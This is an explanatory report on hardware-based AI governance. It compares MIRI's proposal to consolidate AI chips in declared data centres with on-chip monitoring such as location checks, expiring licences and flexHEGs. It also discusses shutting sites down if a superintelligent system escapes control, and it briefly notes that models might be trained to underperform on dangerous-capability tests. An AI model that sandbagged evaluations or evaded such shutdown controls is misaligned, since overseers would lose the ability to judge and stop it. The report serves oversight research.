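# Concentrating AI computing power in known, inspectable data centres: oversight, latency and risk

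## Where AI computing power sits today

Proposals to concentrate AI computing power in known data centres are a form of hardware-based AI governance. They would require most advanced AI chips to sit in a limited number of declared sites, meaning data centres whose operators have reported their location and chips to an authority that may inspect them. Inspectors could check what the chips were doing, and the authority could cut the power if a developer broke the rules. Many supporters have in mind an international agreement to limit catastrophic risks from very capable AI. Rival states would not take each other's word under such an agreement, so they would need another way to check compliance, known as verification. How drastic these proposals are depends a good deal on where the chips already are.

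### Chips, training and inference

AI chips are processors specialised for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The computing power they supply is known in the field as "compute". One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is the source of most public figures on the subject.

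Developers use compute for training and inference. Training makes a model by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring how wrong its output is, and adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a chatbot user's question.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (500 trillion trillion) to train. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit number format now common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years to train Grok 4, and 100,000 of them, about as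 many as xAI used, would need a month. No real cluster reaches its full rated speed, so the actual training would take longer.

Those hundred thousand chips form a "cluster", meaning that they have to work as one machine. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of the examples and calculates how the parameters should change. All the groups then have to pool their results before the next step can start. A large model also does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers divide it among many chips, which exchange intermediate results within every step. If the links between chips are slow, expensive chips sit idle while they wait for data.

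Operators pack the chips used for training tightly because they must exchange data often. One of Nvidia's standard racks is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Newer training methods let distant groups of chips exchange updates only rarely, which makes it less necessary to keep all the chips together, but a single site is still simpler to run. For inference, one copy of a model runs on a fairly small group of chips, and copies that serve different users do not need to exchange data, so an operator can spread them over many buildings.

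AI chips vary so much in speed that counting them is not very informative. Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplying by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calls it an imperfect proxy. It probably understates recent progress in inference, where memory and the links between chips matter a lot. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times in one year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times.

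### Why compute looks governable

The usual argument for governing AI through its hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. They argued that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, mostly lack these properties.

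Large AI data centres are visible from space because they need so much cooling that the equipment stands outside the buildings, usually along with rows of diesel generators and a substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts find sites this way and then estimate their size from the number and type of cooling units. For one Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit document implied. But when they mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. They estimate that about 80% of their figures for a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to rank sites and track their growth, and it partly supports the claim that compute is quantifiable. However, satellite images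 do not show what the chips are working on, and Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using them.

Sellers can withhold compute because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The United States has relied on this since October 2022, when it broadly restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Smugglers still brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, according to an estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, with 660,000 as the middle figure.

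The supply chain is the strongest of the four points. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the chips' finest features. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, concludes that with so few suppliers, it is feasible to track every new chip from the factory onwards or, in the worst case, to halt production. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain in China, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

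### By owner, by country and by site

A concentrated supply chain does not determine where the chips end up. Computing power can be concentrated in a few places, under the ownership of a few firms, or in a few countries, and one kind of concentration does not imply another. The number of places matters most to an inspector, while a regulator who wants someone to answer for a breach cares more about the number of firms. The country matters because a government can enforce its own law only on the chips and companies within its reach.

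Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million H100 equivalents and trace 15.7 million of them to named companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners.

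The companies that use AI computing power often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, and Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a large data centre owned by SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million running worldwide. The rest served Google's and Meta's own laboratories, advertising and recommendation systems, and many cloud customers. A rule addressed to owners would therefore fall largely on companies that rent out computing power, which may know little about what their customers are training.

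AI computing power is almost as concentrated by country. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) places almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in the United States in May 2025, and less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in the European Union. Newer estimates from customs records give a similar US share. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

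Chinese customers owned 1.12 million H100e at the end of 2025, between 5% and 6% of the world total. That excludes smuggled chips, which would raise the share to nearly 9% on the middle estimate. Ownership figures also don't show where chips are located or who uses them, since American cloud companies build data centres abroad and Chinese firms can rent compute offshore.

The gap is just as clear at individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 5–6% of the compute at the largest American site, and about 40% as much per megawatt. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to hold less compute than one Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of the American lead to speed: a typical project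 takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, and 42 in Germany.

Physical concentration is much weaker. Epoch AI currently lists these as the five largest AI data centres in the world:

| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing equipment | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
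| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

These facilities are enormous, and Colossus 2 alone could in principle supply nearly fifteen times the compute that xAI used for Grok 4. But their shares of the world's AI compute are modest. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and their quarterly sales have been doubling about every nine months, so the total has probably more than doubled since then. On that basis, Colossus 2 holds perhaps 3% or 4% of the world total, and the five sites together hold about 12%.

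An estimate based on power gives a similar result. The five largest sites account for 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers. Those 99 sites hold an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, so the five hold roughly 13%. Ownership is much more concentrated, with five companies owning 71% of the world's AI compute. Google has many chips but no site in the table.

Epoch AI's latest estimate, dated December 3, is that the facilities it has identified hold 46% of compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Koopmanschap and Barten, using earlier data, gave the share as only 15%, and by September 2026 it had reached 44%, across 86 sites. Part of the rise must come from new construction, but Epoch AI also expanded its search, so the rise does not show that compute became three times as concentrated in a year. The compute that Epoch AI has not located is not necessarily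 hidden. Its analysts work from public sources, concentrate on large sites and miss many below 100 megawatts. The owners of most chips are known and could be required to say where they keep them.

The trend favours large sites. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre stood at 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is somewhat faster than the growth in chip sales, so the biggest site's share of the total should be rising slowly even without a law to encourage it. Rankings go out of date within weeks. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed New Carlisle first by power and put Colossus 2 about 300 megawatts below Colossus 2's present figure. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for the coming years, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts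 in 2028.

AI compute is already concentrated by owner and by country, but much less so by site. The US government would have to deal with only a handful of companies, nearly all under its jurisdiction, to regulate most of the world's AI compute. Inspecting the same chips on site would require access to well over a hundred buildings or campuses, unless the government made the companies move a large part of their hardware.

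Supporters of consolidation want AI chips kept in a limited number of monitored sites. Others would leave the chips where they are and rely on records of who holds them and on built-in features that report or limit their use. A third group wants to spread computing power widely because it distrusts whoever would control a few large sites. The three groups disagree largely about what inspectors can learn inside a data centre, how much computing would remain outside the declared sites, how much the delay from distant sites would impair robots and other uses that cannot wait for a reply, and whether concentrated sites would become targets or single points of failure, whose loss stops everything that depends on them.

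## The case for moving AI chips into monitored sites

The most detailed plan for consolidating AI chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the race towards more powerful AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article agreement, with commentary on each article, for the United States and China to lead. They present its numbers as best guesses for negotiators to revise.

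They define artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that building one could cause human extinction. They consider even a 10% chance of that unacceptable, so they want to postpone superintelligence until researchers have solved the safety problem, which may take decades. Because a single project anywhere could cause the disaster, the halt would have to cover every country.

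The draft agreement limits the computation used to train AI models as a substitute for limiting what they can do, because developers can estimate computation in advance but learn a model's abilities only after training it. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or put more than 10^23 FLOP of further training into an existing one. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to submit the code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation.

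Such limits are useful only if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. The authors argue that owners could bypass any remote monitoring of today's chips, so inspectors need physical access and must know where the chips are. They call consolidation the only feasible option at present, short of destroying the world's stock of AI chips, though they expect that better security features on the chips could make it unnecessary within a few years.

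### Which chips would move

Article V of the draft, on chip consolidation, applies to "covered chip clusters", which are groups of chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they sit in the same place, if they work together on a task, or if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second. Home internet connections are slower than that, so people with a few chips each would not break the rule by accident. The memory limit makes it harder to split an illegal training run among many small clusters.

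Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit, as would one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals, but it would apply to start-ups and research organisations as well as the big cloud companies.

Each country would have to bring all its covered clusters into declared sites. The largest data centres, those with more than 10,000 H100e, could stay where they are, provided that the authorities could secure them and install monitoring equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100e would move into larger sites. The draft does not specify what would happen to clusters between these sizes, although inspectors would start monitoring them early. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to be in the large sites, based on a statistical fit to the known sizes of AI clusters. If they are right, their plan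 would change who supervises nearly all the world's AI chips but relocate only a minority of them.

The draft also sets no maximum number of sites, but countries must not use so many that monitoring becomes infeasible, and the agreement's technical body could tell them to consolidate further. As an example of accessibility, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so a few hundred data centres would not be an unprecedented number to monitor, though the monitoring inside each one might be much more demanding.

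Owners would keep legal title to their chips. A university whose servers moved to a declared site would use them over the internet, much as cloud customers already do, and the paper does not consider this a great burden. Governments could also buy chips outright, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved theirs voluntarily. If an American owner refused, the paper suggests that the government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use in return for compensation.

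Owners who kept their chips would still lose a good deal of control over them. Countries would have to keep a register of the chips in every covered cluster, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner could not write chips off and then repair them.

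Declared sites should preferably contain no ordinary computers beyond those that support the AI chips, because mixing the two makes it harder to verify what the AI chips are doing. The plan cites a precedent in START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. This part of the plan is tentative, because AI chips often share buildings with other hardware today, and separating them could cause more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

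National authorities would do most of the searching within their own borders, since they can demand sales records and send in the police. Foreign inspectors would check the inventories and accompany chips in transit. The technical body would coordinate this work under an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, each with a veto. Both countries would also continue their own intelligence work. An earlier version of the draft, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gave a central international agency a much larger role in inspections. The current version shifts more of the work to the two governments, in the belief that they will insist on verification based on their own analysis.

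### The 16-chip limit

The cluster limit follows from the limits on training. The authors assume that a training run achieves half of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then manage:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At this rate, they reach 10^22 FLOP in about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10^24 FLOP in 730 days. Someone with an undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could therefore do a run that should have had approval in a week, but would need two years for a prohibited one. Larger clusters get there much sooner, and for this reason an appendix to the draft would bring them under monitoring first:

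| Cluster size | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | under 2 minutes | under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 H100e | under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 H100e | 117 days | 32 years | never |

Large clusters are also the easiest to find. The authors expect governments to know the locations of those above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centres on the first day so that nobody can smuggle chips out.

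This timetable fits poorly with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to consolidate every covered cluster. Two years seems more realistic for chips that have to move. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the receiving sites may need extra capacity first, and a typical American data-centre project takes about 24 months. But they also point out that a staged schedule gives governments more opportunity to hide chips.

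A reader of the published draft objected online that its limit of 16 chips was too low. The largest training runs take about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years for one. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed allowing any cluster that would need at least 50 years to match one, assuming that better methods would make training ten times as efficient. That would set the limit at about 64 H100s.

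That calculation used the H100's 16-bit speed. The authors consider the 8-bit speed more appropriate, and at that speed the same reasoning gives about 32 chips, only twice their limit. As they said in reply, the larger disagreement is about the training limit. The reader wanted to keep models at or below the 2025 frontier, whereas the authors want to stay far below it.

The tenfold allowance for better methods is also less cautious than it sounds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, which would use up the allowance in about two years. Any fixed limit on cluster size has this problem, including their 16-chip limit, so they also want to ban most research into more efficient training. Without a ban, they expect people could eventually train dangerous models on consumer computers, and monitoring data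 centres would no longer be enough. The 16-chip limit therefore depends on a research ban that may be harder to enforce than the limit itself.

MIRI chose such low training limits mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous system. Researchers can forecast fairly well how a larger model will score on the statistical measure used in training, but they cannot reliably infer from that score whether it will have abilities such as doing AI research. Their forecasts also assume fixed methods and data, and both are improving quickly. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after the proposal was written, by which time a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same amount of computation when it was written. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible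 thing is to brake hard.

This is a good argument for a low limit, but it does not explain why the limit should be 10^24 FLOP. MIRI acknowledges this and describes the number as a gamble that nobody could train superintelligence with so little computation using the methods available when the agreement begins. It also accepts that setting limits too low would lose a great deal of value.

Enforcement is the harder problem. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. Its partial answer is that a two-year training run would be longer than any so far, and somebody might notice it. MIRI did not propose a lower limit, partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, though it mentions eight chips as a possible future limit.

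### Cutting the power

Inspectors may not always be able to work out what a cluster is doing, but they can be much more certain that it is switched off. This is the simplest argument for consolidation, and Koopmanschap and Barten base their analysis of enforcement on it. Cameras, power measurements and repeated calculations might all leave some doubt about whether a site is complying, but when all the chips are in controlled facilities, each facility's operator can cut power to all its chips from a single point. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and other methods of verification largely as ways to avoid needing it.

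The MIRI draft requires operators to switch off a set of chips if the technical body decides that its methods cannot verify that the chips comply. Inspectors must then keep checking that the chips stay off. This applies even if the country has broken no other rule. The draft could therefore take effect before verification methods are perfect, though some expensive chips would sit idle in the meantime.

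A short 2024 comment on an internet forum made a similar argument. It proposed putting computing power in known locations and claimed that this would hardly affect the development of advanced AI. The only drawback it mentioned was a little extra delay for robots, which would carry less computing hardware and depend on a nearby data centre. If people suspected that a superintelligent system was out of control, they could visit every site on a paper list and either connect a screen and keyboard directly to the machines to see what was running or start cutting the power at the breakers.

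Unlike the MIRI researchers, this writer wanted AI development to continue, so a person can support consolidation without supporting a halt. But the writer did not estimate the delay, and the effect on robots is not the only drawback. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak sensitive information and that a government could abuse its control over centralised AI infrastructure. They think the risk of authoritarian rule would be greater without an agreement, because if a company built a controllable superintelligence, ten people or fewer might control it.

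The breakers also work only if the people who control them cooperate. Inspectors can confirm that a site is off, but they cannot keep it off against the will of the host country. The draft therefore relies on deterrence. Concentrated chips are easier for other countries to watch and disable, so a government that broke the agreement would expect to lose them, to military force as a last resort. The draft leaves out stronger guarantees that were considered, such as having the United States and China install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently, or keep important hardware in third countries.

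Speed is another difficulty. On the paper's assumptions, the 1,475,000 H100e at Colossus 2 could perform 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes. A real training run would take longer, because no developer could spread one that small efficiently over so many chips, but even 10,000 H100e would need little more than a day. An inspector who arrives 12 hours after the first suspicion may well be too late to stop a prohibited run at a large site. Shutting chips down as a precaution until somebody can verify their use is therefore more dependable than trying to stop a violation in progress.

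How often inspectors would need this precaution depends on how capable existing models are when the agreement begins. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that these models could do much to help create superintelligence. Models have become far more capable since then. If some can now do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would have to check whether anyone is training a new model as well as what models are doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder and possibly infeasible. Their rule would then require operators to switch off many chips that were doing useful and harmless work.

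### Other proposals

Few people who want strict limits on AI have proposed moving the chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared in July 2026, only the MIRI draft requires countries to consolidate their chips. Four of the others are mainly about verification methods and set no limits on training, so their omission of consolidation is not very significant. The remaining three are closer alternatives to the MIRI draft.

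*A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it as relying on licensed developers, approval before training, and cloud companies that check their customers' identities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, has a lower ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. It combines caps on chip production and export controls with inspectors at data centres and firmware that lets a chip run only under a licence.

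Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would leave chips in place and control them remotely. His plan, set out in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, would prohibit training above 10^27 FLOP and running any AI system at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Any tightly linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on what the chips were doing. The United States would start alone, then negotiate an international version.

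Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, is not among the eight. His threshold of 10^26 FLOP would trigger risk assessments and perhaps later a requirement for approval, but not a ban. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres were using their chips, and might eventually inspect the centres. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation. He also proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, which could bring the largest training runs together at highly secured facilities. This resembles consolidation, but it would cover frontier training and leave most other uses of AI chips where they are.

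The table converts limits on speed into H100e at the chip's 8-bit peak.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Extra oversight above | Clusters under special control | Must chips move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | over 16 H100e | Yes, if the cluster is small or the site cannot be secured |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none set | none set | No |
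| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | over 10^17 FLOP/s (about 50 H100e) | No |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | from 10^18 FLOP/s (about 500 H100e) | No |
| Belfield | none set | 10^26 FLOP | large data centres | Only for a joint frontier project |

The ceilings on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Grok 4 would have been legal under *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* if its developer had met their other conditions, but it would have been far over the limit in the MIRI draft. The limits on clusters are much closer together, with *A Narrow Path* starting to regulate clusters at about three times the size of the largest that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

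MIRI's cluster limit is the most permissive of the three relative to the plan's ceiling on training. At half its rated speed, a cluster just below the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need more than 600 years to reach that plan's ceiling, and one just below the limit in *Keep the Future Human* would need about 63 years. Sixteen H100s at half speed would reach MIRI's ceiling in two years. The 16-chip limit is low because MIRI's training ceiling is low, and anyone who accepts 10^24 FLOP as the right ceiling has little reason to allow larger unmonitored clusters.

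These plans also differ on whether an authority can switch off chips that are not in a known building. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre describes chips that would perform a fixed amount of computation and then need new permission to continue, so a regulator could stop a model by withholding that permission. If this worked reliably, it would provide much of the benefit of a central off switch without moving any servers. Scher and colleagues would welcome such a mechanism, but they doubt that on today's chips it could withstand a government determined to break it, and they do not want to wait for better chips.

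## The case for monitoring chips where they already are

An authority that enforces limits on AI needs to know who holds advanced chips, where they are and what they are computing. Supporters of on-chip monitoring argue that the chips could supply most of this information themselves, so moving them into declared sites would be an expensive substitute for better monitoring. The plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues rest partly on this idea. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed technical version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They argue that rival states would benefit from a neutral inspector who reported whether each side was complying and kept everything else secret. But there is no inspector that all the major powers would trust, so the paper proposes building one into the chip.

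The strongest argument for monitoring chips where they already are is that it would disrupt so little. A university could keep its servers, companies could build wherever power is cheap, and anyone who needs fast responses could keep chips nearby. The advantage over the MIRI draft is smaller than this suggests, because that draft would move mainly the smaller clusters, so the main beneficiaries would be owners of a few dozen to a few hundred chips.

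Some monitoring needs no new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to use. It rates cloud companies' billing records as usable now, since they already show how many chips each customer rents, for how long and with what network links. A register that tracks every chip from factory to scrapyard would take some engineering but no new research. But billing records can miss a large job that a customer splits among several cloud companies, and they don't cover firms that run their own chips. A register depends on owners reporting honestly after the sale. On-chip mechanisms, which are built into a chip or its firmware, are meant to fill these gaps.

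### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The mechanism closest to general use checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher, describes it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. If the message contains a fresh random number that the chip must sign with its secret key, the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the reply takes, and because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

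Suppose that a chip should be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

distance ≤ 300 km/ms × 4 ms ÷ 2 = 600 km

Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so the realistic limit on the chip's distance is about 400 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and 26 through a straight fibre, so this chip cannot be in Shenzhen.

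The test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. An owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, and a slow reply might only mean that the network is busy. Regulators would therefore need landmarks reasonably close to wherever chips are supposed to be. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, whose work Ansari reviews, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

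Accuracy is limited because cables bend and equipment adds delays. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to detect smuggling from Malaysia to China, but not to tell whether a chip is in Johor Bahru or Singapore, or to show that it is inside a particular declared site.

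Knowing where a chip is also doesn't reveal who is using it. A Chinese company can rent one in Malaysia without moving it, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules against such remote access, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

### Licences that run out

A chip's owner could block a regulator's shutdown command by unplugging the network cable. An expiring licence, as in Aguirre's plan, avoids this problem because the chip stops unless a renewal arrives.

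James Petrie's design, the most detailed that Ansari covers, gives each chip an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. To renew it, the chip generates a random number and the regulator signs a licence containing that number with a secret key. The chip checks the signature against a public key that its maker built into the circuitry, then tops up the allowance. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot reuse an old licence.

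Petrie would repeat this check in thousands of small blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential piece of logic, so that disabling one would achieve little. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

A milder scheme from the research organisation RAND, called offline licensing, would cut a chip's performance to 1% of normal when its licence expired. Intel already uses a similar method in Intel On Demand, a product that unlocks features of its processors after purchase.

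The smaller each chip's allowance, the sooner a regulator could stop a training run. An allowance of 10^21 FLOP would last one H100 about six days at full speed. But 10,000 H100s with that allowance could together perform 10^25 FLOP before any of them ran out, which is ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a whole training run. To keep them within that ceiling, each chip could get only 10^20 FLOP at a time, or about 14 hours at full speed. Licences short enough to stop a prohibited run would therefore need renewing about once a day, and any failure at the licensing authority would soon stop legitimate work too.

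### Limits on links between chips

Another approach is to let chips compute freely but make it hard to combine them. In one version, a chip could exchange data at full speed with a fixed group of authorised neighbours, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside the group. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes and would take more than three minutes to send over one of the slower links. Ordinary training needs an exchange at every step.

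Limiting link speeds would restrict training much more than inference, but it would fail if developers learned to train models with infrequent data exchanges. They are making progress. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published a calculation of what speed limit would prevent the largest training runs and still allow legitimate scientific computing. Of the mechanisms described here, link limits look the least likely to remain useful.

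### An inspector in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would combine most of these functions. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a general-purpose "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, so it can record the work and also encrypt and sign what it sends out.

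Guarantee processors on many chips could pool their records and produce one signed statement, for instance that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train. A foreign government could check the signature without seeing the model, the data or even the exact total. The processors could also enforce rules, such as pausing a large training run until the model has passed a safety test. The tests are a weak point because developers might train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

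If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and can also blow fuses that ruin the AI chip. That circuit is separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody can set it off remotely. The guarantee processor would block the chip unless it installed a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. These updates would let governments change the rules as AI develops, which they couldn't do if the rules were built into the silicon.

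Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. One open engineering question is how much a chip would slow down when all its traffic has to pass through another processor.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates a mechanism "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if there is no clear way to build it.

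| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness, April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed location checks | Show that a chip is near a known place | Near-term in software; requires R&D to resist serious tampering | No information on use |
| Expiring licences and off-switches | Stop a chip that nobody has reauthorised | Requires R&D | Dependence on whoever signs |
| Limits on links | Prevent chips from forming large clusters | Speculative on the chip; near-term for external limits on cluster size | Training methods that need few exchanges |
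| FlexHEGs | Prove or enforce detailed claims about use | Requires R&D | Years of work on physical security |

The mechanisms that would help most with a treaty between rival states are the least mature. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach data centres. If serious work had started in April 2026, widespread coverage would arrive between late 2031 and early 2034. Ansari warns that this may be too late, because a government can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the chips.

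### What Congress and Nvidia have done

The main legislation is the US Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025 to combat smuggling to China. The original Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips for export. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that year that he also planned to stop chips from starting up without a valid export licence.

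A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Foster later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could of course track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

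Both chambers of Congress still have to vote, but the act will probably become law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chairman whose consent the act needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

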